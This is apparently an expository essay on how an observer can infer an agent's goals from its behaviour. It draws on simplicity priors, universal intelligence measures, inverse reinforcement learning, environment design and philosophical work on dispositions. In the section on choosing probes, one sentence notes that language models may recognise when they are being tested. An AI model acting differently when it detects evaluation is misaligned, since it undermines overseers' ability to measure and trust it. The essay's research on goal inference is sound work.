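The translator between the two systems is tiny, since it only has to subtract the cell's number from 7, but switching between them reverses the result. A few bits make little difference to a situation whose shortest description is a million bits long, but they can matter a great deal when the description is short. A simplicity prior puts most of its weight on situations with short descriptions, so the invariance theorem gives the least protection for the situations that carry most of the weight.

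### Scoring an agent in every environment

Theorists more often put the weights on environments. This covers starting situations too, because a full description of an environment includes how it begins. The best-known example is a measure of intelligence by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007) they compared psychologists' definitions and condensed them into one, an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, write the formal version as

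Υ(π) = Σ w(ν) × V(π, ν),

where the sum runs over all environments ν that a computer could simulate, w(ν) is the simplicity weight 2^−K(ν), and V(π, ν) is the total reward that the policy π can expect in ν, on a scale from 0 to 1, with later rewards discounted. A policy called AIXI, which Hutter had defined earlier, gets the highest possible score. It believes in each environment to the degree that the weights specify, and always takes the action with the highest expected reward.

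The reward comes from the environment and signals how well things are going. Legg and Hutter decided against building a goal into the agent, because an observer could then test it on only that goal. Telling it a new goal each time would require it to understand language, which even dogs and cats do badly. A reward signal works more like giving a dog treats for doing tricks.

This makes Υ a measure of competence with the goal already given, so it can't reveal what an agent is after. An agent that ignored the reward and made paperclips would get a low score however cleverly it made them. In *measuring intelligence and reverse engineering goals*, Jessica Taylor starts from this complaint and argues that it would be a mistake to call a paperclip maker stupid because it produces so few staples. Taylor proposes to measure intelligence by how far an agent tends to achieve things that help with almost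 any goal, such as harnessing energy. The observer then compares agents with the same design and intelligence and looks for remaining differences. A paperclip maker and a staple maker would behave alike for a long time while they gathered energy, but they would eventually make different objects, and that difference would look like a goal.

A small example in the post shows how such a search might go. An agent begins in a state called "start" and can move left or right, then stays there forever. It stores a value for each state and always moves to the state with the higher value. The values of "left" and "right" can be any two numbers, but the value of "start" has to equal the larger of them. Someone who wants to change what the agent pursues without making it less competent can therefore adjust "left" and "right" freely, but can't adjust "start" alone. The freely adjustable values are the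 place to look for a goal, and they are harder to find when the states form long chains or loops.

One advantage of this method is that it doesn't require assuming that a mouse's brain contains a utility function. But the word "tends" refers to a range of environments, as it does for Legg and Hutter, so the observer still needs to weight those environments to measure intelligence. Goals and intelligence may also be hard to separate. An agent that wanted to die as soon as possible would gather few resources, so it would count as unintelligent even if it was very good at getting what it wanted. The post also acknowledges that spreading weight evenly over possible goals gives different results depending on how one parameterises them, which is the same problem as with the thirteen starts.

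### Comparing goals with mechanical descriptions

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, apply the weights to explanations of behaviour. They ask whether an observer does better to describe a system as a device, by listing which outputs follow which inputs, or as an agent, by naming a goal and working out the moves from it. Their informal examples come from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Newton's laws explain why a falling stone follows a parabola, but "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't. For a neural network that plays Go well, a mechanical description is an enormous list of numbers, while "it wants to win" is very short. A thermostat is a borderline case because the two descriptions are about equally simple.

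In the general theory, each device gets a weight of 2 to the power of minus its description length, and goals can get weights in the same way. The observer adds up the weighted probabilities that the devices give to the system's actual moves, does the same for the agents, and compares the two totals using Bayes' rule, starting from even odds. To allow for mistakes, the theory assumes that each agent takes one of the best moves with probability 1 − ε and some other move with probability ε, and the calculation averages over every value of ε.

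Orseau and his co-authors tried this in a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device could react only to what was directly ahead and to its own last move, which gives 24 contexts and about 3 × 10^14 possible rules. An agent could be seeking any of the four balloons, each weighted equally. The table gives the negative log-probability of each path, so a lower number means a better explanation.

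| What the system did | As a device | As an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Went straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Took a roundabout route to a balloon | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Set off for one balloon, then went to another | 64.5 | 30.3 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

For the system that went straight to a balloon, the difference of 6.85 means odds of about 940 to 1 in favour of an agent. The system that took a roundabout route used 66 steps when 36 would have been enough, but it still counts as an agent because its balloon was difficult to reach. The system that changed its mind counts as an agent only if the calculation allows agents to switch goals occasionally. Otherwise, its score as an agent is 92.1, and the calculation favours the device explanation.

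All these figures come from the path the system actually took, and the weights help to choose between explanations of that path. The system turned at every wall in this grid, but it might have gone straight for a balloon in another grid, and that would not change the calculation. So someone can accept a simplicity prior over goals and still hold that only the situations the system met count.

Using description length alone also puts a fixed limit on the odds in favour of "agent", however long the observer watches. A device can contain a planning routine that turns any goal into moves, so describing an agent as a device adds at most the length of that routine. Orseau and colleagues suggest a prior that also penalises slow computation, which counts against devices that plan. Because an agent's planning is not penalised, almost anything might then look like an agent, so they suggest doubling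 the penalty on the length of a goal to compensate. That correction is reasonable, but the verdict in borderline cases then depends on how large a correction the observer chooses.

### Goals that are much simpler than the behaviour

The AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy has proposed a definition that puts a price on goals and on beliefs about the environment at the same time. Let U be a utility function, ζ a set of beliefs about which environment the agent is in, and ζ₀ the simplicity prior over all computable environments. A policy π has goal-directed intelligence of at least g if there are some U and ζ for which every policy π′ that does at least as well as π satisfies

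K(π′) ≥ D(ζ₀‖ζ) + K(U) + g.

K(π′) is the complexity of the rival policy, and K(U) is the complexity of the goal. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures in bits how far the beliefs ζ depart from the simplicity prior. The remainder, g, is the number of bits by which the behaviour is more complicated than the goal and beliefs that explain it.

Suppose the goal takes 50 bits, the beliefs take another 30, and no policy shorter than 1,000 bits does as well. Then g can be as high as 920. The contrived utility function that only restates the policy takes about as many bits as the policy, so it gives a g close to 0. The inequality also covers rival policies, because if a short policy achieved the goal equally well, the extra complexity of the agent's long policy would serve no purpose.

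The definition seems to have a loophole. "Do whatever is best for U, given ζ" is itself a description of a policy, and it is hardly longer than U and ζ together, so it looks as though g could never be large. Kosoy first dealt with this by including computational resources, such as time and memory, in the measure of complexity. It can be easy to check whether someone has won a game of chess and very hard to work out how to win. She later noticed that the definition also makes sense without counting these resources, because the simplicity prior is uncomputable even though each environment in it is computable. A policy that is optimal under this prior may have no program at all, in which case g is infinite and the policy is "perfectly" goal-directed. With U and ζ fixed, she notes, g is essentially the quantity in Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power*, which rates an optimiser by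 how improbable it would be to do as well by chance.

A related formula appears in Kosoy's plan for building an AI that works out what its user wants and helps them get it, which *PreDCA* summarises and *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) develops under another name. Given the program of an agent, the probability that it has the utility function U is

P(U) ∝ 2^−K(U) / P(a random policy does at least as well by U as the agent's own).

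The numerator favours simple goals, and the denominator favours goals that the agent achieves unusually well. If goal A takes 10 bits to describe and one random policy in 2^10 matches the agent, its score is 1. If goal B takes 20 bits but one random policy in 2^25 matches the agent, its score is 2^5, so B is 32 times as probable as A.

One objection is that a "random" policy has to be drawn from some prior. Suppose that an agent has four actions at each step, that all sequences of actions are equally likely, and that the contrived goal "do exactly what this program would do" takes 1,000 bits to state. After T steps, only one sequence in 4^T satisfies this goal, so the denominator of its score shrinks by two bits per step. This cancels the penalty for complexity after 500 steps, and the score then grows without limit. A simplicity prior over policies solves the problem. A random draw then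 produces the agent's own policy with a probability of about 2^−1000 however long the agent runs, so the contrived goal's score stays near 1. By comparison, a 50-bit goal that random policies match with a probability of only 2^−900 scores 2^850.

These definitions depend on what the agent would do in environments it will never see, which brings back the problem that nobody has a record of that behavior. *Finding Goals in the World Model* suggests inferring a person's utility function from what they have done and from what an AI's world model predicts they would do in hypothetical scenarios, again with a simplicity prior over goals. Much of the evidence then consists of the model's predictions, which draw on sources such as psychology and neuroscience. This makes the approach usable in principle, but any mistake in predicting what people would do in strange situations carries over into the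 inferred utility function.

### An agent that fears hell

AIXI gets the highest score on Legg and Hutter's measure if both use the same reference machine. Leike and Hutter show that it can do very badly if they use different ones. For any computable policy, such as "do nothing", they describe an environment that behaves like the ordinary mixture of all environments as long as the agent follows that policy, but sends the agent to "hell" the first time it does anything else. Hell is an absorbing state where the reward is 0 forever. This environment is very simple on some universal machine, so an agent that bases its beliefs on that machine will take the threat seriously.

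Suppose its beliefs give the hell environment a weight of 10/11 and the ordinary mixture 1/11. If it disobeys, the most it can expect is 1/11, or about 0.09, because it gets nothing in the hell environment. If it obeys, it can expect whatever "do nothing" would ordinarily earn, since the two environments are identical for an agent that never disobeys. So it will obey whenever that is more than 0.1. It will never find out that the threat is empty, because everything it observes fits both environments equally well. Leike and Hutter also describe an agent that earns 1 for each bit it predicts correctly. Its beliefs can keep it on a policy that gets every third bit right, even though it could do better by flipping a coin.

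The measure can fail in the same way. For any computable policy, there is a reference machine on which it scores almost as high as any policy can. AIXI itself can score almost 0 on a badly chosen machine. Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure is entirely subjective.

Leike and Hutter agree that these machines are unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. In 2010, Markus Müller tried weighting each machine by how short a program other machines need to simulate it, but this failed because no stable set of weights exists. Another idea is to accept only machines with a short translator to and from some standard machine. The bad machine in the example above would probably pass this test. It can run the standard machine's programs with a translator of only 4 bits. The translator in the other direction has to describe the policy that the threat enforces, but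 "do nothing" presumably doesn't take long to describe. The rule also leaves open which machine should be the standard.

Simplicity priors work much better for prediction. A forecaster that uses one will make only a limited number of extra mistakes after a change of machine, because each mistake corrects its beliefs. AIXI corrects its beliefs about the results of its actions in the same way, but only for actions it takes. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that more exploration helps, for instance if the agent sometimes acts as though an environment drawn at random from its beliefs were the real one. An observer whose score depends on badly chosen weights has no comparable remedy.

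Kosoy answers that her measure doesn't depend on the reference machine in this way. Every term in the inequality shifts by at most a constant when the machine changes, so g does too, and a policy with infinite g on one machine has infinite g on all of them. This is an improvement, but it is only useful when g is large compared with the constant. If g can differ by 100 bits between two machines, the difference between an agent with a g of 20 and one with a g of 60 means little.

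She also intends the divergence term to exclude dogmatic beliefs like the fear of hell, but the definition seems weaker here than it looks. The term depends on how much weight the beliefs leave for the simplicity prior. The fearful agent's beliefs leave it 1/11, so the penalty is at most about 3.5 bits, and it is the same whether the threat enforces "do nothing" or a table of a thousand arbitrary moves. As long as following the table earned a moderate reward under ordinary beliefs, only policies that roughly followed it would do as well under the fearful ones. Those policies would all be complicated, so g would be high for an agent that was only reading moves off a list. Penalizing the full description length of the feared environment would presumably fix this.

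### Telling goals from mistakes

Even with perfect weights, an observer has to decide which parts of the behaviour express the goal and which are errors. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that an observer can't do this from behaviour alone. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p. The planner is a rule that turns any reward function into a policy, and it contains all of the person's rationality and biases. An observer who knows the policy π has to find the pair for which p(R) = π. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every state, so adding more starting situations couldn't help.

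Many pairs fit. For the corridor robot, they include the following:

- The robot has no preferences at all, and its planner produces this policy whatever the reward function is.
- It wants to make exactly the moves it makes, and its planner always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- It wants to avoid making those moves, and its planner always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.
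- It wants to reach the charger, and plans well except in cell 2.
- It wants to stay away from the charger, and its planner does the opposite of what a good one would do, except in cell 2.

A simplicity prior does not pick out the fourth pair. Applying a planner to a reward function produces the policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy. Each of the first three pairs adds only a line or two to the policy, so they are about as simple as a pair can be. The last two are equally simple, to within a few bits, because two minus signs turn one into the other. An observer who chose the wrong one of these two would give the robot the opposite of what it wanted.

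Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without proving it, that the correct pair for a human is considerably more complicated than the degenerate ones. The correct pair would have to state the size of every bias. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seems to have been stronger for chocolate than for wine. A correct planner has to include that difference. People's judgements about what is rational also vary between cultures, and can even depend on the order of the questions. A pair that matched these judgements would therefore contain information that isn't in the policy.

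Kosoy's definition avoids part of this result. It rules out the robot that wants to make exactly the moves it makes, because that goal is as complicated as the policy. It also rules out planners that aim at the worst outcome, because it allows only goals that the agent is good at achieving. But this restriction is an assumption about planning, and Armstrong and Mindermann agree that such assumptions would help. They call them normative assumptions, because they concern what counts as approximately rational and can't come from observation alone. People must already share some of these assumptions, since they often agree about what others want and where others go wrong.

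Kosoy has also questioned whether an observer needs to identify the goal at all. Someone who wants to help an agent only needs to act in ways that the agent's goal would favour. She conjectured that if two different goals both explain a highly intelligent policy, whatever is best for one will be nearly best for the other. That would make the remaining ambiguity harmless. However, she thinks her formal statement of the conjecture is probably false, though another version might hold.

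Another suggestion is that apparent mistakes are sensible behaviour in a different set of situations. Many human biases, for example, might be the best use of limited brainpower in the environments our ancestors lived in. Armstrong and Mindermann consider this possible in theory but extremely difficult in practice, and they object that it treats human goals as roughly the same as evolution's. It also means counting situations because our ancestors lived in them, rather than weighting all possible situations by simplicity.

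The most natural normative assumption may be that mistakes are rare. Orseau and colleagues make a similar assumption when they give every agent a single rate of error. But under each of its two candidate goals, the corridor robot makes exactly one mistake, in cell 2 or in cell 3, so which mistake is rarer again depends on the weights of those two cells.

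## The view that the observer should choose the test situations

An observer who starts the corridor robot in cell 3 learns more from one move than from a thousand runs that start in cell 4. The robot goes right, but it would go left if its goal were to reach the nearest exit. People who want the observer to choose the situations would rather run tests like this one than collect more runs that fit both goals.

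This approach also seems to avoid the problem of weights, but only if the agent can't make mistakes. If an agent always does what is best for some goal, one wrong prediction rules out a candidate goal, however rare or odd the situation. The observer only has to find the goals that pass every probe. This works well in theory, and several theorems give the number of probes needed.

### Why one environment is not enough

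Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of working out an agent's reward function from its behaviour. The observer usually knows the possible states, the actions, and the probability that each action leads from one state to another. The observer also knows the discount factor, a number below 1 by which the agent multiplies a reward for each step it has to wait. In 2000 the computer scientists Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell showed that a reward function explains an optimal agent's policy exactly when it satisfies a set of linear inequalities, which require the chosen action in each state to be at least as good as every alternative. A reward function that gives the same reward everywhere always satisfies them, because it makes all actions equally good.

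Less trivial alternatives can also fit the same behaviour. Suppose an agent at a door can stay there or go through into a passage, where it can pick up a parcel or turn back. Its discount factor is 0.9. Under the "parcel" rule, it gets 1 for picking up the parcel. Under the "door" rule, it gets 0.9 for going through the door, loses 1 for turning back, and gets nothing for the parcel. Measured from the door, going through and picking up the parcel is worth 0.9 under both rules. In the passage, picking up the parcel is worth 0.19 more than turning back under both. The same actions are best by the same margins under either rule, so an observer can't tell which rule the agent follows by watching it in this house. If the house is rebuilt so that the door opens onto a dead end, the agent still has a reason to go through under the door rule, but not under the parcel rule.

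Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, show how general this is. Their agents get a small bonus for acting unpredictably, so they choose better actions more often but take every action sometimes. Let π(a | s) be the probability that the agent takes action a in state s, T(s′ | s, a) the probability that this leads to state s′, γ the discount factor and λ the size of the bonus. Then for any function v whatsoever, the reward

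f(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

produces exactly the observed policy, and v(s) turns out to be the total that the agent can expect from s onwards. Behaviour in one environment therefore says nothing about v. With 10 states and 5 actions, the reward function has 50 unknown numbers, while the policy supplies only 40 independent ones, since the probabilities in each state add up to 1. The other 10 are the values of v.

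All of this assumes that the observer sees the whole policy. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers the case where the starting distribution is fixed as well. In that case, the observer can also change the reward at will in any situation that the agent reaches with probability zero. For the robot that always starts in cell 4, those situations include cells 2 and 3.

A second environment often removes the ambiguity. Cao and colleagues prove that two environments are enough to determine the reward, up to an added constant, if they differ in a suitable way. Roughly, this means that no change to v in one environment, other than adding a constant, has the same effect on the reward as some change to v in the other. Two discount factors can also be enough. In a numerical test with 10 states, 5 actions and a random reward function, they first fitted a reward to the policy of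 an agent with a discount factor of 0.95. The fitted reward reproduced the policy almost perfectly but was wrong. When they added the policy for a discount factor of 0.25, the errors in the reward fell by an order of magnitude.

Two environments suffice here partly because the agents are slightly random. How often such an agent takes an action shows how much better that action is than the alternatives, whereas an agent that always takes the best action shows only which one is best. The observer must also know λ, both discount factors and the rules of both environments. Few observers know an agent's discount factor, which measures how patient it is, and even fewer can change it.

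The choice of environment also matters. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) describes two small grids with the same kinds of square in different layouts. A learner taught in the first grid recovers a reward that works in both, but a learner taught in the second can fail in the first. An observer who only wants to predict the agent may not need to identify its reward completely. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a 2022 proof that an incompletely identified reward can still transfer to new environments, as long as the transition rules of the observed environments are linearly independent.

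### An experimenter with a free hand

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish ambiguity that experiments can remove from ambiguity they can't. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 in four states lead to the same behaviour in every environment as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. These are the same goal in different units, so the observer doesn't need to tell them apart. Other ambiguities come from the environment. In their example, an agent in a walled grid takes the shortest path to a square x from wherever it starts. It may value only x, or it may also value a square y on the way. In a different maze, where x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4, the agent goes to y, which shows that it values y too.

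They first imagine an experimenter who can make any action lead anywhere. The agent always acts optimally, its reward depends only on the state it is in, and the experimenter sees its full policy each time. The procedure is then a pair of simple searches:

1. Pair up the states. In each pair, one action keeps the agent where it is and the other moves it to its partner, so its choice shows which state it prefers. Keep the winners and repeat until one state is left. Do the same with the losers to find the worst state.
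2. In each remaining state, let the agent either stay for good or take a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best with probability 1 − α. If it gambles at α = 0.2 but stays at α = 0.3, the state is worth between 0.7 and 0.8 on a scale from worst to best. Halve the range each time.

A single environment can test all the pairs, or all the gambles, at once. With 16 states, finding the best state takes 4 experiments, finding the worst takes another 4, and 7 more determine every remaining value to within 0.01. In general, the number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of d/ε, where d is the number of states and ε is the permitted error.

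The exception is an agent that is indifferent between all states. It may do anything, including what an agent with a definite goal would do, and the procedure may then return that goal. This exception is reasonable if the observer already knows that the agent wants something, but it is a serious gap if the observer is asking whether the agent has a goal at all, because the procedure will return one either way.

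### Choosing from a limited set of environments

Real experimenters can add walls to a maze, but they can't make a step in one corner end in another. For experimenters limited in this way, Amin and Singh propose a greedy procedure. It tracks the set of all reward functions that fit the behaviour so far and picks the environment with the largest guaranteed reduction in that set's volume, whichever of the remaining rewards is the true one. If the best possible strategy could guarantee a certain reduction with n environments, the greedy procedure gets within ε of that reduction with n × ln(V/ε) environments, where V is the starting volume. Getting within a thousandth of V therefore takes about seven times as many environments as the best strategy uses.

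They tested an approximate version in simulated mazes of 10 by 10 squares. One square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. The error was the largest mistake in the estimated value of any square. With a single maze, it stayed above 5, even for the best of 100 random mazes and the best settings of a standard method. After 25 mazes, the greedy procedure had an error of 0.27 and the better of two random methods had an error of 0.97. The latter is almost the full value of a square worth 1, so the random mazes had not reliably shown which squares the agent cared about slightly. The greedy procedure had reached that error after 16 mazes and was still improving, while the random methods seemed to have stalled.

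Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2024), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use a different rule that needs only sample walks, not the full policy. They look for the environment in which a policy based on their current beliefs about the reward would fall furthest short of policies that know the reward. In a maze with three goal squares and some lava, three rounds of two walks each were enough to locate all the goals and nearly all the lava. In a fixed maze, the subject only went to the nearest goal. Some randomly generated mazes had no route to any goal, so the walks in them revealed nothing. Their rule tends to avoid such mazes because every policy does equally badly there, so having the wrong beliefs makes no difference.

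They also tried simulated control tasks, including three with jointed bodies that hop, run or swim. Each method used 50 demonstrations. The table gives the score of a policy trained on the inferred reward in environments new to the method. A random policy scores 0 and the expert scores 100.

| Task | Designed environments | Random environments | One environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 71 | 53 | 52 |
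| Hopper | 52 | 56 | 34 |
| HalfCheetah | 35 | 40 | 16 |
| Swimmer | 69 | 53 | 44 |

Using several environments beat using one in every task, though only barely for random mazes. Designing the environments carefully helped in the maze and swimmer tasks but made no clear difference in the other two, where the gaps are about the size of the statistical error. In the swimmer task, a method that copied the expert's movements without estimating any reward scored 130 and beat all three methods that did estimate one. This is a reason not to infer goals for their own sake. When the expert's habits still work after the change, an observer can predict well without knowing what the habits are for.

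### Changing what actions do

Most of these probes move walls, which changes the effects of the agent's actions. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. A firm would set a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to prices. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe would not grow if the pipe were wider, so it is not trying to stop the water. Kenton and colleagues object that the method Orseau and colleagues proposed for telling agents from devices looks only at what a system actually does, and so might count the rock as an agent.

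Their example is a mouse between two squares on an icy floor. It chooses left or right, and ends up where it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so choosing right gets the cheese 70 per cent of the time and choosing left 30 per cent. If an experimenter changes the ice so that the mouse slips three times in four, a mouse that wants the cheese should learn to choose left, because that usually takes it to the right, while a mouse that merely likes choosing right will keep choosing right. The experimenter could also test the mouse by moving the cheese so that it is on the right only one time in ten.

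For this test, the experimenter has to make lasting changes to the rules that determine which position each choice leads to and which reward each position brings. The mouse also has to learn about the changes, for instance over many trials, and the experimenter should record its policy only once the policy has stopped changing. If the experimenter instead moves the cheese once without the mouse's knowledge and the mouse goes to the wrong side, that shows only that the mouse didn't know the cheese had moved.

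Under this requirement, a thermostat is not an agent, because it would not adapt if an engineer rewired its heater to cool the room. The thermostat together with its design process is an agent, because its designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring. Kenton and colleagues treat a neural network the same way once its training has ended. They consider it an important insight that simple systems get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them, and this seems right. An observer therefore can't always learn what a finished system is trying to do by changing its surroundings, and would sometimes have to train it again.

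In the corridor, the owner could make the robot's usual starting position, cell 4, informative by changing the effects of its actions. The owner would swap the pit and the charger and tell the robot. A robot that seeks the charger but dislikes long walks, with the preferences that fitted its earlier behaviour, would now go left from cell 4, while a robot that seeks the nearest exit would still go right. A robot that follows a fixed list of moves would also go right from cell 4, but in cell 3 it would go right while the exit-seeking robot would go left.

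### Finding out what the agent believes

So far the observer has assumed that the agent knows how its environment works. If the robot in cell 2 believes that something blocks the way to the right, its move to the left is weak evidence of whether it wants the charger.

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) shows how to recover such information from an agent that takes instructions. Its method infers the environment from the agent's policy and goal, whereas inverse reinforcement learning infers the goal from the policy and environment. The observer gives the agent composite goals that offer a choice between two incompatible tasks. For example, the agent might succeed either if a lever works at most 30 times in 100 pulls or if it works more than 30 times, but it must commit to one of these outcomes with its first action. A competent agent will pick the likelier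 one. The observer can estimate how often the lever works by moving the threshold until the agent's choice changes.

Their proof assumes that the environment has finitely many states, that its rules stay the same, that the agent sees its state completely, and that it can get from every state to every other. The corridor fails the last condition, since nothing leaves the pit. Let P be the true probability that an action has a given result, n the largest number of steps in the instructions the agent can follow, and δ its failure rate compared with the best possible agent. The estimate then differs from P by at most

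√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

When P is 0.5 and the agent always acts optimally, the limit is 0.1 for n = 51 and 0.01 for n = 5,001. At a failure rate of one half, the limit for n = 51 rises only to 0.14. Rare events are harder to estimate, because when P is 0.01 and n is 51, the limit is about 0.02, twice the probability itself. A capable agent may therefore know almost nothing about results it seldom needs to consider. The observer can learn nothing about the environment's probabilities in this way from agents that pursue only immediate outcomes.

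In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, Richens and colleagues trained agents that failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to them. The recovered model was still accurate on average, and its error fell roughly in proportion to one over the square root of n. The method recovers how the world really works. If the agent is instead close to optimal according to its own model, which may be mistaken, the same procedure recovers that model. An observer could perhaps use instructions to learn an agent's beliefs, then leave it alone and infer its goal from what it does. This would require the agent to use the same beliefs in both cases.

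Sometimes the observer can't run a probe and has to predict its result. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (Doering, Malladi and colleagues, 2026) tested such predictions on simulated pedestrians who walk between 24 places, such as food outlets and classrooms. The researchers gave the pedestrians fixed preferences and sometimes false beliefs about which places are closed. A neural network learned to infer these preferences and beliefs from movement and to predict the destination, using 2,040 walks labelled with the true preferences and beliefs. Halfway through a walk, the researchers edited the inferred preferences or beliefs and recorded the network's new prediction. They then gave the simulated pedestrian the same edited preferences or beliefs and let the simulator choose where it would go.

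The two destinations matched in only 6 to 22 per cent of cases, depending on the condition. The pedestrian's choice was among the network's top five in 33 to 47 per cent, compared with 21 per cent for five places picked at random. Even a perfect predictor would sometimes miss, because the simulator draws destinations partly by chance. Editing preferences had a far larger effect than editing beliefs. In tests that changed only the network's inputs, a new preference shifted roughly 14 to 34 percentage points of probability towards the matching kind of place, while marking the likely destination as closed lowered its probability by only 1.5 to 2.4 points. The pedestrians also walked almost directly to their goals, and the network was given the possible goals and beliefs in advance. Doering and colleagues fairly interpret the result as consistency under controlled conditions. An imagined probe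 is a poor substitute for a real one if prediction is this imprecise even when the designers know everything about the agent.

### When the choice of probes decides the answer

Amin and Singh's method depends on the agent acting optimally in every probe, because a single mistake permanently eliminates its real goal. Suppose an observer of the corridor robot has two candidate goals, "reach the charger" and "reach the nearest exit", and can distinguish them by starting the robot in either cell 2 or cell 3. If the observer tries cell 3 first, the robot goes right, so the observer rules out the exit and is left with the charger. An observer who tries cell 2 first sees the robot go left and concludes that its goal is the nearest exit.

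The problem is partly that the list of candidate goals is too short. A goal that weighs the charger against the distance can fit the results of both probes, and if the list includes such goals, the order of the probes doesn't matter. But a longer list again requires a penalty for complicated goals, which has all the difficulties of a simplicity prior.

The alternative is to keep the two simple goals and allow for mistakes. Suppose the robot departs from its goal one time in ten, independently each time. Every trial in cell 3 multiplies the odds in favour of the charger goal by 9, and every trial in cell 2 divides them by 9. Three trials in cell 3 and one in cell 2 give odds of 81 to 1 for the charger, while reversing those numbers gives 81 to 1 for the exit. The number of trials in each cell now affects the answer as the weights did before, so an observer can get a preferred answer by choosing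 where to run more trials, without misreporting anything.

These odds are also far too extreme because they assume the trials are independent. The robot does the same thing every time in the same cell, so later trials there add no evidence. A better model would allow for systematic mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour alone can't separate goals from mistakes, so that model has to draw on something else, such as knowledge of how the robot's sensors fail.

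An agent can also misunderstand a test situation. More unusual environments may in theory be better at distinguishing between possible goals, but the agent is less likely to understand them. A mouse, for example, would need a long time to understand a maze where it can either stand still or enter a lottery between the best and worst places in the world. Language models pose another problem because they may recognise that they are being tested.

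Giving the agent time to learn creates a different problem. The methods that combine several environments assume that the agent's goal is the same in all of them, but a mouse that has just eaten is less interested in cheese, and a system that keeps learning may acquire a different goal. Kenton and his co-authors need the policy to change in response to a probe, but an observer inferring a goal also needs the goal to stay the same. The observer can check for a change by returning to the original situation at the end and seeing whether the agent still behaves as it did. The check isn't conclusive, because two different goals can produce the same behavior in that situation, which is why the observer wanted probes.

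The simplest protection against a biased choice of probes is to write down beforehand the rival goals, the probes, the number of trials in each, and how mistakes will count. The list of goals should include "none of these". An automatic rule such as the greedy procedure also helps, because it chooses probes for what they would reveal, whichever candidate goal is true. It also helps to test an inferred reward in environments that weren't used to infer it, as Kleine Buening and colleagues did in part of their evaluation.

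Fixing the plan in advance stops an observer from adjusting it to the results, but it doesn't make the plan fair. An observer who decides beforehand to test only cell 3 has still guaranteed a result that favours the charger. One remedy is to let a supporter of each goal choose the same number of probes. The charger's supporter would presumably choose cell 3 and the exit's supporter cell 2, and each goal would then fail once. This tie is more useful than the one in cell 4, where both goals predicted everything correctly, because it shows that neither goal describes the robot.

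## The view that the right situations depend on the question being asked

Philosophers have met the same problem in defining dispositions such as fragility and solubility. A disposition is a property that concerns what a thing would do, and a thing can have one without ever showing it. The natural definition, that a glass is fragile if it would break when struck, doesn't specify which blows count. No glass would break if a feather struck it, and even a steel bar would break under a hard enough blow. Someone has to choose the blows, just as someone has to choose the starting cells for the corridor robot. On the fourth view, the right choice depends on why we are asking.

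### Finks, masks and mimics

Settling on a moderate blow is not enough, because the surroundings can change the result. Lewis (1997), in *Finkish Dispositions*, imagines a sorcerer who is fond of a certain glass and will instantly cast a spell to toughen it if anything strikes it. The glass is fragile now, since it is identical to the others from the same production line, yet it wouldn't break if struck. Philosophers call this a fink, a case where the test removes the disposition before it can show. Finks needn't be magical. A live wire is disposed to electrocute anyone who touches it, but a fast circuit breaker would cut the current in time.

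Tugby gives a parallel case for goals, using Scheffler's cat at the mousehole. The cat's owner is ready to offer it salmon the moment a mouse appears, and the cat much prefers salmon. The cat is after a mouse now, but it would lose interest if one came out.

A mask blocks a disposition's effect without removing the disposition. A glass wrapped in packing material is still fragile, but the packing stops it from breaking. Tugby applies this idea to goals by adapting an example of a bird of prey that always wounds its victims but never kills them. If the bird is trying to kill but its victims' shadows confuse it, the shadows mask its goal.

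With a mimic, the effect occurs without the disposition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) repeats Lewis's example of a styrofoam dish that makes an annoying noise when struck. A man nearby hates the noise so much that he would tear the dish apart if he heard it. The dish would therefore break if struck, but it isn't fragile. The bird of prey can also serve as an example, because it behaves exactly as if it wanted to wound its victims and let them live.

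Lewis's repair is to ask what would happen if, for long enough after the blow, the glass kept the inner structure that makes it fragile. This handles the sorcerer case, and a similar condition on the cat's desires handles the salmon case. Lewis's condition doesn't handle the packing case, because a wrapped glass keeps its structure and still survives.

Another approach is to say that a glass would break, or a cat would catch its mouse, unless something interfered. In 1976 the philosopher Andrew Woodfield considered a clause of this kind, which set aside any obstacles to the goal. Tugby replies that a list of every possible obstacle would never end. If an obstacle is whatever prevents the outcome, the clause excludes nothing, since any system would reach any outcome unless something prevented it, and even a stone would count as trying to reach the moon, with gravity as an obstacle.

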